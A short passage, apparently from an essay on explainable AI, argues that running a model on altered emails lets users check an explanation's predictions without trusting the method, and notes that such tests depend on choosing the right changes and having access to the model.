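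Such tests also help answer an objection from Durán and Jongsma, which Buijsman discusses. They ask why anyone should believe that an explanation method describes a model correctly, and argue that any evidence for the method would itself need justification. But when an explanation predicts S's score for an altered email, a user can check the prediction by running S, without having to trust the method.

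The test works only if someone thinks of the right change and has permission to run the model. A researcher who varied only the number of links in foreign emails might notice that the original surrogate missed a curve, but would not discover that S ignores the sender's country.
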